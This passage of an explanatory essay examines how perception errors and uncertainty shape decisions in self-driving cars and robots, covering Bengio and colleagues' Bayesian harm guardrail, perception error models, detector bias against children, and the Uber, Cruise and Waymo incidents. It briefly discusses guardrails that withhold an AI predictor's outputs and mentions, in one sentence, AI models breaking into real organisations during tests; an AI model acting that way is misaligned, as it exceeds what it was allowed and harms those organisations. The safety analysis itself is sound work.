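A system can be designed to wait before it acts. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked a hazard.

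The value of asking a person depends on how often the answer is right and how long it takes. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for help, which makes sense when a car is waiting at a confusing road closure. But a car moving at 30 mph travels about 67 metres in the five seconds an answer might take. The worker also needs to see what matters. If the worker is looking at the same dark image as the classifier, the answer may increase confidence in the decision without making it much more accurate.

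### Machines that never move

A robot that stops whenever it is in doubt, which seems the safest response, can end up unable to move. This is called the freezing robot problem, and it is worst in crowds. Suppose a delivery robot must cross a station hall past 20 people and calculates a 1% chance of bumping into each. If these chances are independent, it has an 18% chance of bumping into at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). A 5% limit on that risk would keep it at the door until the crowd thinned out.

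Planning further ahead can make this worse, because the predicted positions spread out until they cover the whole floor. The roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that better predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a robot that ignores how they react to it will fail to find a way through even when there is one. They proposed predicting the movements of the people and the robot together. This should get the robot across the hall, but it becomes dangerous if the robot relies on someone who has not seen it to step aside.

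Stopping can also hurt people. A car that halts in the fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that halts at a junction may block an ambulance. A planner must therefore estimate the harm from stopping, just as it does for braking and driving on.

### The price of knowing more

Better inputs would reduce many of these doubts but would have drawbacks, such as the surveillance that the car in Lundgren's example would need to recognise grandmothers. The benefit would also be tiny, because the information could change the car's action only when it had to choose between hitting a grandmother and hitting someone else. That may never happen in the car's lifetime, but the car would scan faces on every journey. Recognising white canes is a much better trade-off, because it doesn't require identifying anyone and it improves the car's predictions whenever a blind person is near the road.

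Privacy remains a problem even if sensitive data is avoided. Lundgren cites researchers who predicted people's politics and sexuality from their Facebook likes. Recordings of streets could be just as revealing, for example if they showed the same person entering a clinic every week. Pedestrians would lose privacy without having chosen to use the car, and they could not easily opt out.

More inputs also tend to make a system larger and harder to understand. Lundgren distinguishes between two things people may want from a transparent system, an explanation they can understand and a way to trace a decision from input to output. A patient needs an explanation to give informed consent to treatment, while crash investigators need to trace the decision to find and repair the fault. Lundgren presents the link between inputs and opacity only as a rule of thumb, and there are exceptions. Adding a heat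 sensor, for example, can make braking easier to explain, because "the object was warm" is a simpler reason than anything a network could extract from the shading of a dark coat.

The extra processing time matters when a decision has a deadline. Suppose a rule forbids an act if its chance of killing someone is above a limit. A system with many inputs may reach its deadline with an unfinished estimate on the wrong side of the limit, even though a cruder calculation would have finished and given the right answer. Lundgren points out that designers cannot solve this by optimising once, because the time available varies between situations. They could have the system make a rough estimate first and refine it while time allows, but they would still have to decide how rough an estimate it may act on.

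Lundgren wants designers to compare the available technical options and ask how much certainty justifies the cost of each. For instance, they might ask how important it is to know that a probability is between 0.99 and 1 rather than between 0.8 and 1. The break-even probability helps answer this. That improvement doesn't help the night-time car, because it should brake in either case. Narrowing an estimate from "below 2%" to "below 0.5%" is much more useful, because it lets the car drive on.

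### Preparing for the worst plausible theory

All these calculations use a single probability, which may come from a mistaken theory of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that considers many theories. When several theories fit the evidence equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which, averaging their estimates of the probability of harm can give too low a figure because the wrong theories may outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate avoids this, since the true probability cannot be higher.

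Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail weights each one by its posterior probability, or its probability given the data. For example, a car approaching a bus stop might use three theories of how people there behave.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of serious injury if the car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| People wait on the pavement | 60% | 0.1% |
| People sometimes step out | 30% | 0.5% |
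| People run across for the bus | 10% | 6% |

The average chance of injury is 0.81%, so a guardrail that limits this average to 1% would let the car keep its speed. The guardrail by Bengio and colleagues ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, then applies the limit to the highest estimate among the theories it keeps. Under the least probable theory, which has a probability of 10%, the chance of injury is 6%. If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps this theory and blocks the action because 6% is over the limit. If α is 0.2, it drops this theory and allows the action because the highest remaining estimate is 0.5%.

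The guarantee depends on choosing α small enough. Data produced by the true theory can be misleading for a while, but the chance that they ever push its posterior probability below δ times its starting probability is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that starting probability, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed source, but it holds only after "enough" observations, and they do not say how many.

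The proofs assume that the true theory is on the list of candidates and starts with a probability above zero. If none of a car's theories allow for a sofa falling off a lorry, the proofs don't cover that case. The list can be infinite only if its members can be numbered one by one, and the software must be able to compute the posterior probabilities. The designers also need a definition of harm and data relevant to it.

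A long list of theories makes the guardrail very cautious. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a thousand and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. The guardrail can then block an action because of a theory that almost nobody would take seriously.

Bengio and colleagues saw this caution in a test with a simulated gambling machine. A player could pull any of ten levers up to 25 times, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, preventing most explosions but also most winnings. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average over all theories, sometimes with fewer winnings and more explosions. Even with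 a guardrail that used the true probabilities, many explosions occurred when it allowed a 10% risk per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Jeffrey had criticised a more extreme version of this approach, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which picks the option whose greatest possible risk is smallest. Jeffrey objected that anyone who always follows it acts as if this were the worst of all possible worlds for them. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had an account of when. The guardrail is less extreme because it leaves out implausible theories. Choosing α still means deciding how implausible a danger must be before the machine may ignore it, and that should depend on the danger. A value of α suitable for a burst tyre may be far too high for an explosion in a city.

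Engineers who assess software reliability use a related method when they cannot agree on starting probabilities. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how to update every starting distribution that fits what the assessors are willing to assume. The result is the lowest updated probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. The more the assessors can justify assuming, the closer this probability comes to an ordinary estimate.

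The guardrail has since become part of a larger proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends building a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how its predictions could control what it releases. People have to define the harm to be avoided. The software then estimates the probability p of that harm if it releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set amount.

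Measuring added risk by the change in log-odds can give similar scores to very different increases in expected harm. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds about 0.81. A threshold of 1 would allow both answers, although the second adds a hundred times as much expected harm.

The 2026 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that understates danger in the coordinated way that a large harm would require. The proof does not cover errors caused by missing data. It also does not cover cases where withholding an answer is dangerous, because the comparison treats withholding as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold. They also say a system that takes actions needs a conservative default to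 fall back on, but the night-time car has no default that is safe for everyone.

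## How a perception error reaches the choice

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a robot with a perfect moral reasoner could make mistakes when translating raw sensor readings into morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering.

To isolate the problem, Briggs imagines a robot with one moral rule that is too simple to misapply. It must not knock down a tower of drinks cans that belongs to anyone but its operator. A red tower belongs to someone who is away, so the robot refuses an order to knock it down. But if the operator steers the robot in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, it knocks the tower down, because nobody has programmed it to infer that driving forward will have that effect. A programmer can add that inference, but will then need to add others, such as one for a neighbouring tower that would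 fall onto the red one. A robot that checked every such possibility might never finish. Finding the consequences that matter without examining all the others is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

False information can also come from people. The operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot knocks it down. An improved robot trusts its sensor instead, so the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower, which no sensor can check. Briggs's next version stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order. This stops the liar, but the robot also disbelieves an honest user who mixed up the towers and wants to correct the mistake. To do better, the robot would have to estimate how often its sensors fail and how often people lie, so applying even a one-line moral rule depends on probabilities.

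### What each kind of error does to the risks

In the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, a pedestrian whom the detector misses adds nothing to the risk cost. The planner may therefore lower that cost by moving the vehicle away from someone it has detected and towards the pedestrian it missed.

Some driving rules allow for people hidden from the car's sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules under which a car passing a parked van must allow for somebody behind the van who may step out at any reasonable speed. This precaution works only if the software registers that the view is blocked. If a pedestrian stands in plain view and the detector misses her, the rule does not protect her, because the software treats her position as visible and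 empty.

A wrong class leads to a wrong predicted path and a wrong estimate of harm. In the earlier example, a pedestrian hit by a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s had a 23% chance of serious injury. If the software classifies her as another 1,500 kg car, her estimated change of speed falls from 9.5 to 5 m/s and her estimated chance of serious injury falls to under 5%. The real planner would also switch to its separate curve for people inside vehicles, and the predictor would forecast her path as if she were a car.

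Some perception errors directly change how much weight the planner gives a person's safety. Geisslinger and colleagues discount the risk to people who break traffic rules. If the car misreads a traffic light, a driver crossing on green may appear to be running a red light, and the planner then gives that driver's safety less weight.

When tracking software loses an object, it also loses the record of how the object has moved. Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, so she will reach it in 1.3 seconds. If the software loses her and starts again, it has one position and no estimate of her speed, and a predictor that treats new objects as stationary will predict that she stays at the kerb. A few more readings correct the prediction after a single loss, but after repeated losses the predictor can keep treating her as stationary until it is too late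 to brake. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe discarded an object's history each time it changed the object's class.

Position errors are especially troublesome when they affect every object at once. A camera that points one degree too far to the left misplaces everything 30 metres ahead by about half a metre. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, the predicted distance between their centres was 2.5 metres and the collision probability was 2.3%. If the camera error means the real distance is 2 metres, the probability is about 16%. The same error makes objects on the other side of the road appear closer than they are, which can lead the planner to steer towards the cyclist.

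If a car detects an object that isn't there, it may brake and endanger its own passengers and the people behind it, or swerve and endanger a cyclist. False detections far from the car's path can also change what Geisslinger and colleagues' planner chooses, because it divides total risk by the number of detected road users. If a passenger and a cyclist have a total risk of 0.012, their average is 0.006. Falsely detecting eight pedestrians on the pavement, each at practically no risk, reduces the average to 0.0012. The penalty for a slower journey stays the same, so the planner becomes more likely to endanger the cyclist to save time. Eight real pedestrians at a safe distance would have the same effect, which suggests that the fault lies partly in the formula.

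### When an error changes the action

Suppose the object ahead of the night-time car has a 2% chance of being a person, but the classifier reports 0.2%. The planner computes

- driving on: 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012
- braking hard: 0.005

and drives on. The real expected harm of driving on is 0.012, so the error causes 7 additional serious injuries in every 1,000 such encounters. The car's log would contain a correct calculation that gives a good reason for not braking, and anyone who checked only the arithmetic and the choice rule would find nothing wrong.

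If the classifier had reported 1%, the planner would have computed 0.006 for driving on and braked, as it would with the correct figure. An error does damage here when it puts the reported probability on the wrong side of the break-even point, about 0.83%. The amount of damage then depends on how far the true probability is from that point.

| True probability of a person | Reported probability | The car's action | Extra serious injuries per 1,000 encounters |
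|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | Drives on | 7 |
| 2% | 1% | Brakes | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | Brakes | 0 |
| 0.9% | 0.8% | Drives on | 0.4 |
| 0.2% | 2% | Brakes | 3.8 |

The largest error in the table, 50 percentage points, is harmless because it doesn't change the action. The smallest error changes the action, but this matters little because the two actions are almost equally good when the probability is so close to the break-even point. The last row shows that overestimating a danger can also hurt people, in this case mostly those behind the car.

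A planner with more options has more break-even points, so more errors will change its action, but each change may do less harm. In an earlier example, easing off the accelerator caused 0.0001 serious injuries and reduced the chance of injuring a person from 0.6 to 0.4. A car that receives the false report of 0.2% eases off, because it computes an expected harm of 0.0009 for easing off and 0.0012 for driving on. The true figure for easing off is 0.0081, which is 0.0031 more than for braking hard, and less than half the added harm the same error causes without that option.

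### Adding realistic errors to a simulation

Real perception errors are harder to assess, because several occur together and last for different lengths of time. Planners are also often tested on input without errors. According to *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), prediction and planning software normally assumes that its input is correct, although no real perception system is free of errors.

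A perception error model adds errors to a simulation without simulating the sensors. It takes the true list of objects, removes or shifts some of them as a real perception system would, and passes the altered list to the driving software. This requires far less computing than generating artificial camera images and lidar echoes for every moment.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models for Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran its perception software on 1,000 recorded drives from Boston and Singapore and compared its output with human labels. Their model first randomly determines whether the software detects an object, with a probability that depends on whether it detected the object a moment earlier. If the object is detected, the model adds random errors to its distance and direction. All these probabilities vary with where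 the object is and how much of it is visible.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model to a front camera, another to lidar, and a third to camera, lidar and radar together. Then they had Apollo drive through three simulated scenarios 500 times with each model. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle ahead. They regard coming that close as about as serious as a collision.

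| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but it placed her so far from her true position that Apollo did not predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this danger. Adding a slower vehicle made the camera system safer, because the car was already driving more slowly when the pedestrian stepped out.

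The model never produces false alarms, because it can only alter objects that are really there, so a result of 0% cannot be used to judge needless braking. The result also applies to only one version of Apollo. Other driving software might handle position errors better or missed detections worse.

Later models imitate detectors more closely. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to generate realistic errors. These errors raised the collision rate of a planner that had learned to drive by imitating recorded drivers, by up to 85%. The figure comes from a stress test that looked for damaging errors, so it shows how fragile the planner can be and does not predict how often a car would crash. It suggests that a planner's results with perfect input can be a poor guide to its safety.

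### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Engineers usually compare detectors by how many objects they find and how accurately they place them. These scores can penalize missing a car parked in the distance as much as missing one braking just ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes scoring a detector by how much its errors change what a planner does.

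They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be at each moment over the next few seconds. The network's output is a map of probabilities. They run it once with the true objects, which gives a distribution P, and once with the detected objects, which gives Q. The score, called planning KL-divergence, is

the sum, over all future moments and positions, of P × ln(P / Q)

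The score is zero if the two distributions are identical, so a perfect detector scores zero. In a simplified example with two positions, the planner assigns 90% to "stopped" and 10% to "past the crossing" when its input includes a pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the figures become 10% and 90%, the score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses only a distant parked car and the figures become 88% and 12%, the score is about 0.002.

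On recorded city drives, the new score penalised misses more heavily when the missed vehicle was close or fast. The dataset's standard score stayed roughly the same wherever the missed vehicles were. Philion and colleagues also showed people scenes where the two scores disagreed and asked which errors were more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people agreed with the new score, though comments suggested that some had not understood the task.

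However, a large change in the plan can do less harm than a small one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a car that makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, which hurts nobody. A small swerve into a real obstacle does more damage.

Li and Yang therefore work with expected utility. They calculate how much better the best action is than each alternative, first with the true state of the world and then with the perceived one. An error's score is the largest reduction in that advantage, so errors that leave every comparison unchanged score zero. For example, if the night-time car mistakes a bin for a bush, the comparison between braking and driving on stays the same because both objects are harmless and neither will move.

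At a true probability of 2%, braking is better than driving on by 0.012 − 0.005 = 0.007. If the detector reports 1%, the calculated advantage falls to 0.001, a loss of 0.006. If it reports 0.2%, the advantage becomes a disadvantage of 0.0038, a loss of 0.0108. Li and Yang's score therefore rates the 1% report as more than half as bad as the 0.2% report, although the car still brakes at 1% and nobody is worse off. This is misleading for judging a single decision but quite sensible for choosing between detectors, because an error slightly larger than the 1% report could stop the car from braking and cause injuries.

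In one of Li and Yang's tests, a car travelling at 14 m/s fails to detect a stationary vehicle. By other scores, the miss is worse the closer the vehicle is. By Li and Yang's score, it is worst at 30 metres, which is about the car's stopping distance with gentle braking. At 20 metres, the car would hit the vehicle even if it detected it.

That reasoning needs more care for a pedestrian. At 20 metres, braking could still cut the impact speed from 14 m/s to about 9 m/s, assuming that roughly 5 of the 30 metres are reaction delay. On the invented injury curve, this lowers the chance of serious injury from about 58% to 17%. A score meant to reflect moral harm therefore needs a utility function that depends on both whether the car hits someone and how hard.

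Li and Yang tested their score by asking 10 human drivers to compare 258 pairs of real scenes that it ranked differently from another score. The drivers preferred Li and Yang's score to the standard score in 82% of cases and to planning KL-divergence in 61%. As a detector went through 15 rounds of training, its standard score tended to keep rising, but neither planner-based score improved much after the seventh round. Engineers who relied on the standard score would have kept training the detector for accuracy that did little for the driving.

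Both methods inherit the faults of the planner they use. If a planner ignores people on the pavement, a detector can miss all of them without lowering its score. Philion and colleagues report that the scene where their detector scored best included several pedestrians who weren't there, which did not matter because the car was waiting at a light. Once the car moved off, these false detections could have lowered the average risk in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues. Li and Yang therefore warn against comparing scores from different planners.

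Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar standard for everyday driving. They accept a sensing system if the action it leads to is nearly as good as the action that perfect information would lead to:

quality of the action chosen from the perceived scene ≥ quality of the action chosen from the true scene − ε

This must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and designers can allow small mistakes more often than large ones. Both qualities are measured in the true scene, so an action doesn't score higher for looking good in a misperceived one.

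An example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows why distance errors alone are a poor test of perception. A car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more, but if the vehicle is at the roadside, the car doesn't need to brake. An error of 5 metres is only 3.3% of the distance, yet it can make the car mistake one position for the other. The researchers therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane.

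The probability in this standard comes from recordings of human drivers, so it can hide poor results in rare conditions, as an average calibration error can.

### Sensors that fail together

For dangerous mistakes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much stricter target of one accident caused by the car's own mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, so they propose building three subsystems on different technologies and using the majority result to determine whether a situation is dangerous.

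The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each misses it with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that a given pair does so is p². There are three pairs, so the majority's chance is at most 3p². To allow for some dependence, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pair fails together at most c times as often as independent subsystems would:

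chance that the majority misses a danger ≤ 3cp²

The same limit applies to false alarms, so the total is at most 6cp². With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 1, this is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. They conclude that testing each subsystem separately on about 100,000 examples would be enough.

How often a majority of subsystems misses a danger depends heavily on how often they fail together. Suppose each of three subsystems misses 1% of dangers. If their errors are independent, the majority misses about 0.03%. Now suppose that half of each subsystem's misses happen in fog so thick that all three fail together, while the other half remain independent. The majority then misses about 0.51%, or 17 times as many, although each subsystem still misses only 1%. Adding two more subsystems that also fail in thick fog could not bring the rate below 0.5%.

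Testing the subsystems separately cannot measure c, because it does not record joint failures. Testing them together on the same 100,000 examples would hardly help. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 10,000, a given pair of subsystems misses the same danger once in a million examples, so the test would probably include no such case. With these values, the upper bound on the total error rate would be 6 in a million, 6,000 times the target.

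Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect a low c. Radar works in bad weather, when cameras do not, and metal objects that confuse radar are unlikely to confuse a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that are not there. These are good arguments for mixing technologies, but they do not cover every case. Piazzoni and colleagues note that lidar can perform worse on dark, unreflective surfaces, so a camera and lidar could both miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at night.

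Majority voting also gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, as a 50% detection threshold does. If one subsystem detects a person and two do not, the vote goes against braking, but the chance that someone is there may still be well above the level that justifies braking. Combining the readings into a probability avoids this problem if the software accounts for correlation between the subsystems.

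Suppose an object has a 10% chance of being a person, and the car has two heat sensors that each detect 90% of people and give false alarms for 5% of other objects. If one sensor gives no alarm, the probability falls to 1.2%. If neither gives an alarm and the software treats them as independent, its estimate falls to 0.12%, which is below the break-even point for braking, so the car drives on. But if the sensors always give the same reading, the second adds no information, so the probability is still 1.2% and the car should brake. Counting the same evidence twice causes about 1.9 more serious injuries per 1,000 such encounters.

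### Who the detectors miss

Pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets. On average, their miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset pairs. Average miss rates differed little between men and women, or between people with lighter and darker skin.

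The evidence on skin colour is mixed. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites a test in which two widely used detectors were more accurate for light-skinned people, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still lists a higher miss rate for darker skin among the known biases. These findings may be compatible with similar average results for light and dark skin, because results depend on the detector and the images, and an average over day and night can hide a gap that exists only at night.

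The finding about children is more consistent, and *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* describes an older study that found the same with simpler detectors. One likely cause is that children occupy fewer pixels, so *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, which evaluates eight detectors, examines how height in the image affects the gaps between groups. If size explains the whole gap, a sharper camera should help, but if children are also harder to detect at the same size in the image, the detector probably needs more pictures of children in its training data.

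If a car detects some people less reliably than others, it can put them at greater risk even when its planner treats everyone equally. Suppose a car has to pass between an adult and a child. In the middle of the road, it exposes each to a risk of 400 in 100,000. If it moves away from one of them, that person's risk falls to 100 in 100,000 and the other's rises to 1,200. A planner that detects both will stay in the middle, whether it minimises total risk or tries to equalise the risk between them. If it detects only one, it will move away from that person and towards the other.

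Let the detector miss 10% of adults and 30% of children, independently of each other. It then detects both people in 63% of encounters, only the adult in 27%, only the child in 7% and neither in 3%, when the car stays in the middle. The child's average risk is

0.63 × 400 + 0.27 × 1,200 + 0.07 × 100 + 0.03 × 400 = 595 in 100,000

while the adult's is 375. The child bears almost 60% more risk, although the planner gives both people the same weight in every calculation.

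Most of this difference would not appear in the planner's log, because the log contains no risk for people the car did not detect. When the car detected the child, the logged risk averages 370 in 100,000, compared with 310 for the adult. An auditor who relied on the log would conclude that the child's risk was about a fifth higher than the adult's.

Giving children's risk more weight is a poor remedy, because the weight has no effect when the car fails to detect the child. It can only compensate in encounters where the car detects both the child and an adult. If the child's risk counts triple, the planner steers the car towards the adult in all those encounters.

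| Planner and detector | Child's risk per 100,000 | Adult's risk per 100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, detector misses more children | 595 | 375 | 970 |
| Child's risk counts triple, same detector | 406 | 879 | 1,285 |
| Equal weights, detector misses 10% of each group | 445 | 445 | 890 |

The extra weight reduces the child's risk by about a third, but it more than doubles the adult's and raises the total. Better detection of children lowers the child's risk and the total. It raises the adult's risk somewhat, because the adult no longer benefits from the car's failure to detect the child.

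The collective planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues has the same weakness, because it estimates other road users' uncertainty from the car's own sensor data and so cannot account for anyone the car has failed to detect. Until detectors improve, designers can make the car slow down wherever children are likely, such as near schools and playgrounds, which also protects children the detector misses.

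## Decisions that looked justified: incidents traced to their inputs

When a machine hurts or endangers someone, its decision may look sensible in its own records. Investigators have documented three incidents on American roads in enough detail to compare what each car's software estimated with what was there. A fourth incident involved AI models that broke into real organisations during tests.

### Tempe, 2018

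On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

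| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
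| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software could classify objects as pedestrians, but it never classified the woman as one. It also never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed the woman's class, it erased the record of her movement, so it treated her as a new, stationary object.

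For about four seconds, driving on was consistent with these estimates, because a car doesn't need to brake for a stationary object outside its lane or a bicycle that stays in the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass the object on the right. That would have been reasonable if the object had been stationary, but the woman was walking to the right.

1.2 seconds before impact, the software still misidentified the woman but correctly predicted a collision. The car did not brake hard because Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her. If braking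 within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, but would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

In this last stage, the action no longer matched the software's estimate. A rough calculation shows the rule's effect. The car covered about 22 metres in the final 1.2 seconds. Braking within the software's limits over that distance would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the braking force had to build up slowly. Uber later raised the limit on the build-up to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. On the invented injury curve used earlier, the chance of serious injury is about 85% at 39 mph, 73% at 35 mph and 27% at 23 mph.

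If hard braking causes 0.005 serious injuries, as it does for the night-time car, suppressing it was the better choice under the old limits only if fewer than about 4 in 100 alarms were real. Under the new limit, it is better only if fewer than 1 in 100 are real. Uber's concern about false alarms was legitimate, but the rule applied the same delay however strong the evidence of a hazard was. Uber removed the suppression after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company told investigators that false emergency braking had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

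Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off in automated mode, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied mainly on the operator to handle emergencies. Her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up for 5 seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included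 Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco moments after another car struck her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

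The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and for a Nissan in that lane that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Within a second the software lost track of her, and then detected her only intermittently.

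She then entered the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it. The taxi sped up slightly, sent its braking command a quarter of a second before the impact, and hit her at 18.6 mph. One of its front wheels ran over her. Cruise has called the taxi's collision with her unavoidable, but according to Koopman, Exponent's analysis found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

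Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose whether the taxi should stay where it was or pull over, depending on where the impact was, who was involved and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is often safer than standing in a traffic lane. The software misread the frontal impact as a side impact and chose to pull over. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when the software detected that a wheel was slipping. The software never recognised that someone was underneath, and without the wheel slip the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

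Pulling over followed the software's rule for a "side impact" but did not suit everything else the software had recorded. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian, had lost her, and had then hit something in its lane that the software treated as a possible person. Even if the impact had been on the side, she could have been lying next to a wheel. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

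The two possible mistakes also carry very different risks of harm. Remote workers were connected to the taxi's video and sound within five seconds of the impact. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting five seconds in the lane has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and that pulling over with someone under the car has a 90% chance. Moving off at once is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 9,000. A chance that low is hard to believe just after a car has hit something that may be a person. Pulling over also had no benefit here, because the taxi was already in the outermost lane, though an error in its map concealed this. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

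### Austin, 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The taxi sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not explain why the worker answered this way. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the taxi.

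If the bus had had no active signals, driving on would have been right, so the action suited the answer. Whether it suited the taxi's evidence depends on how much weight the answer deserved. Suppose the software put the chance of active signals at 90% before it asked. Suppose also that remote workers wrongly answer "no" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "no" for 98% of those without. After a "no", the probability of active signals is

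(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

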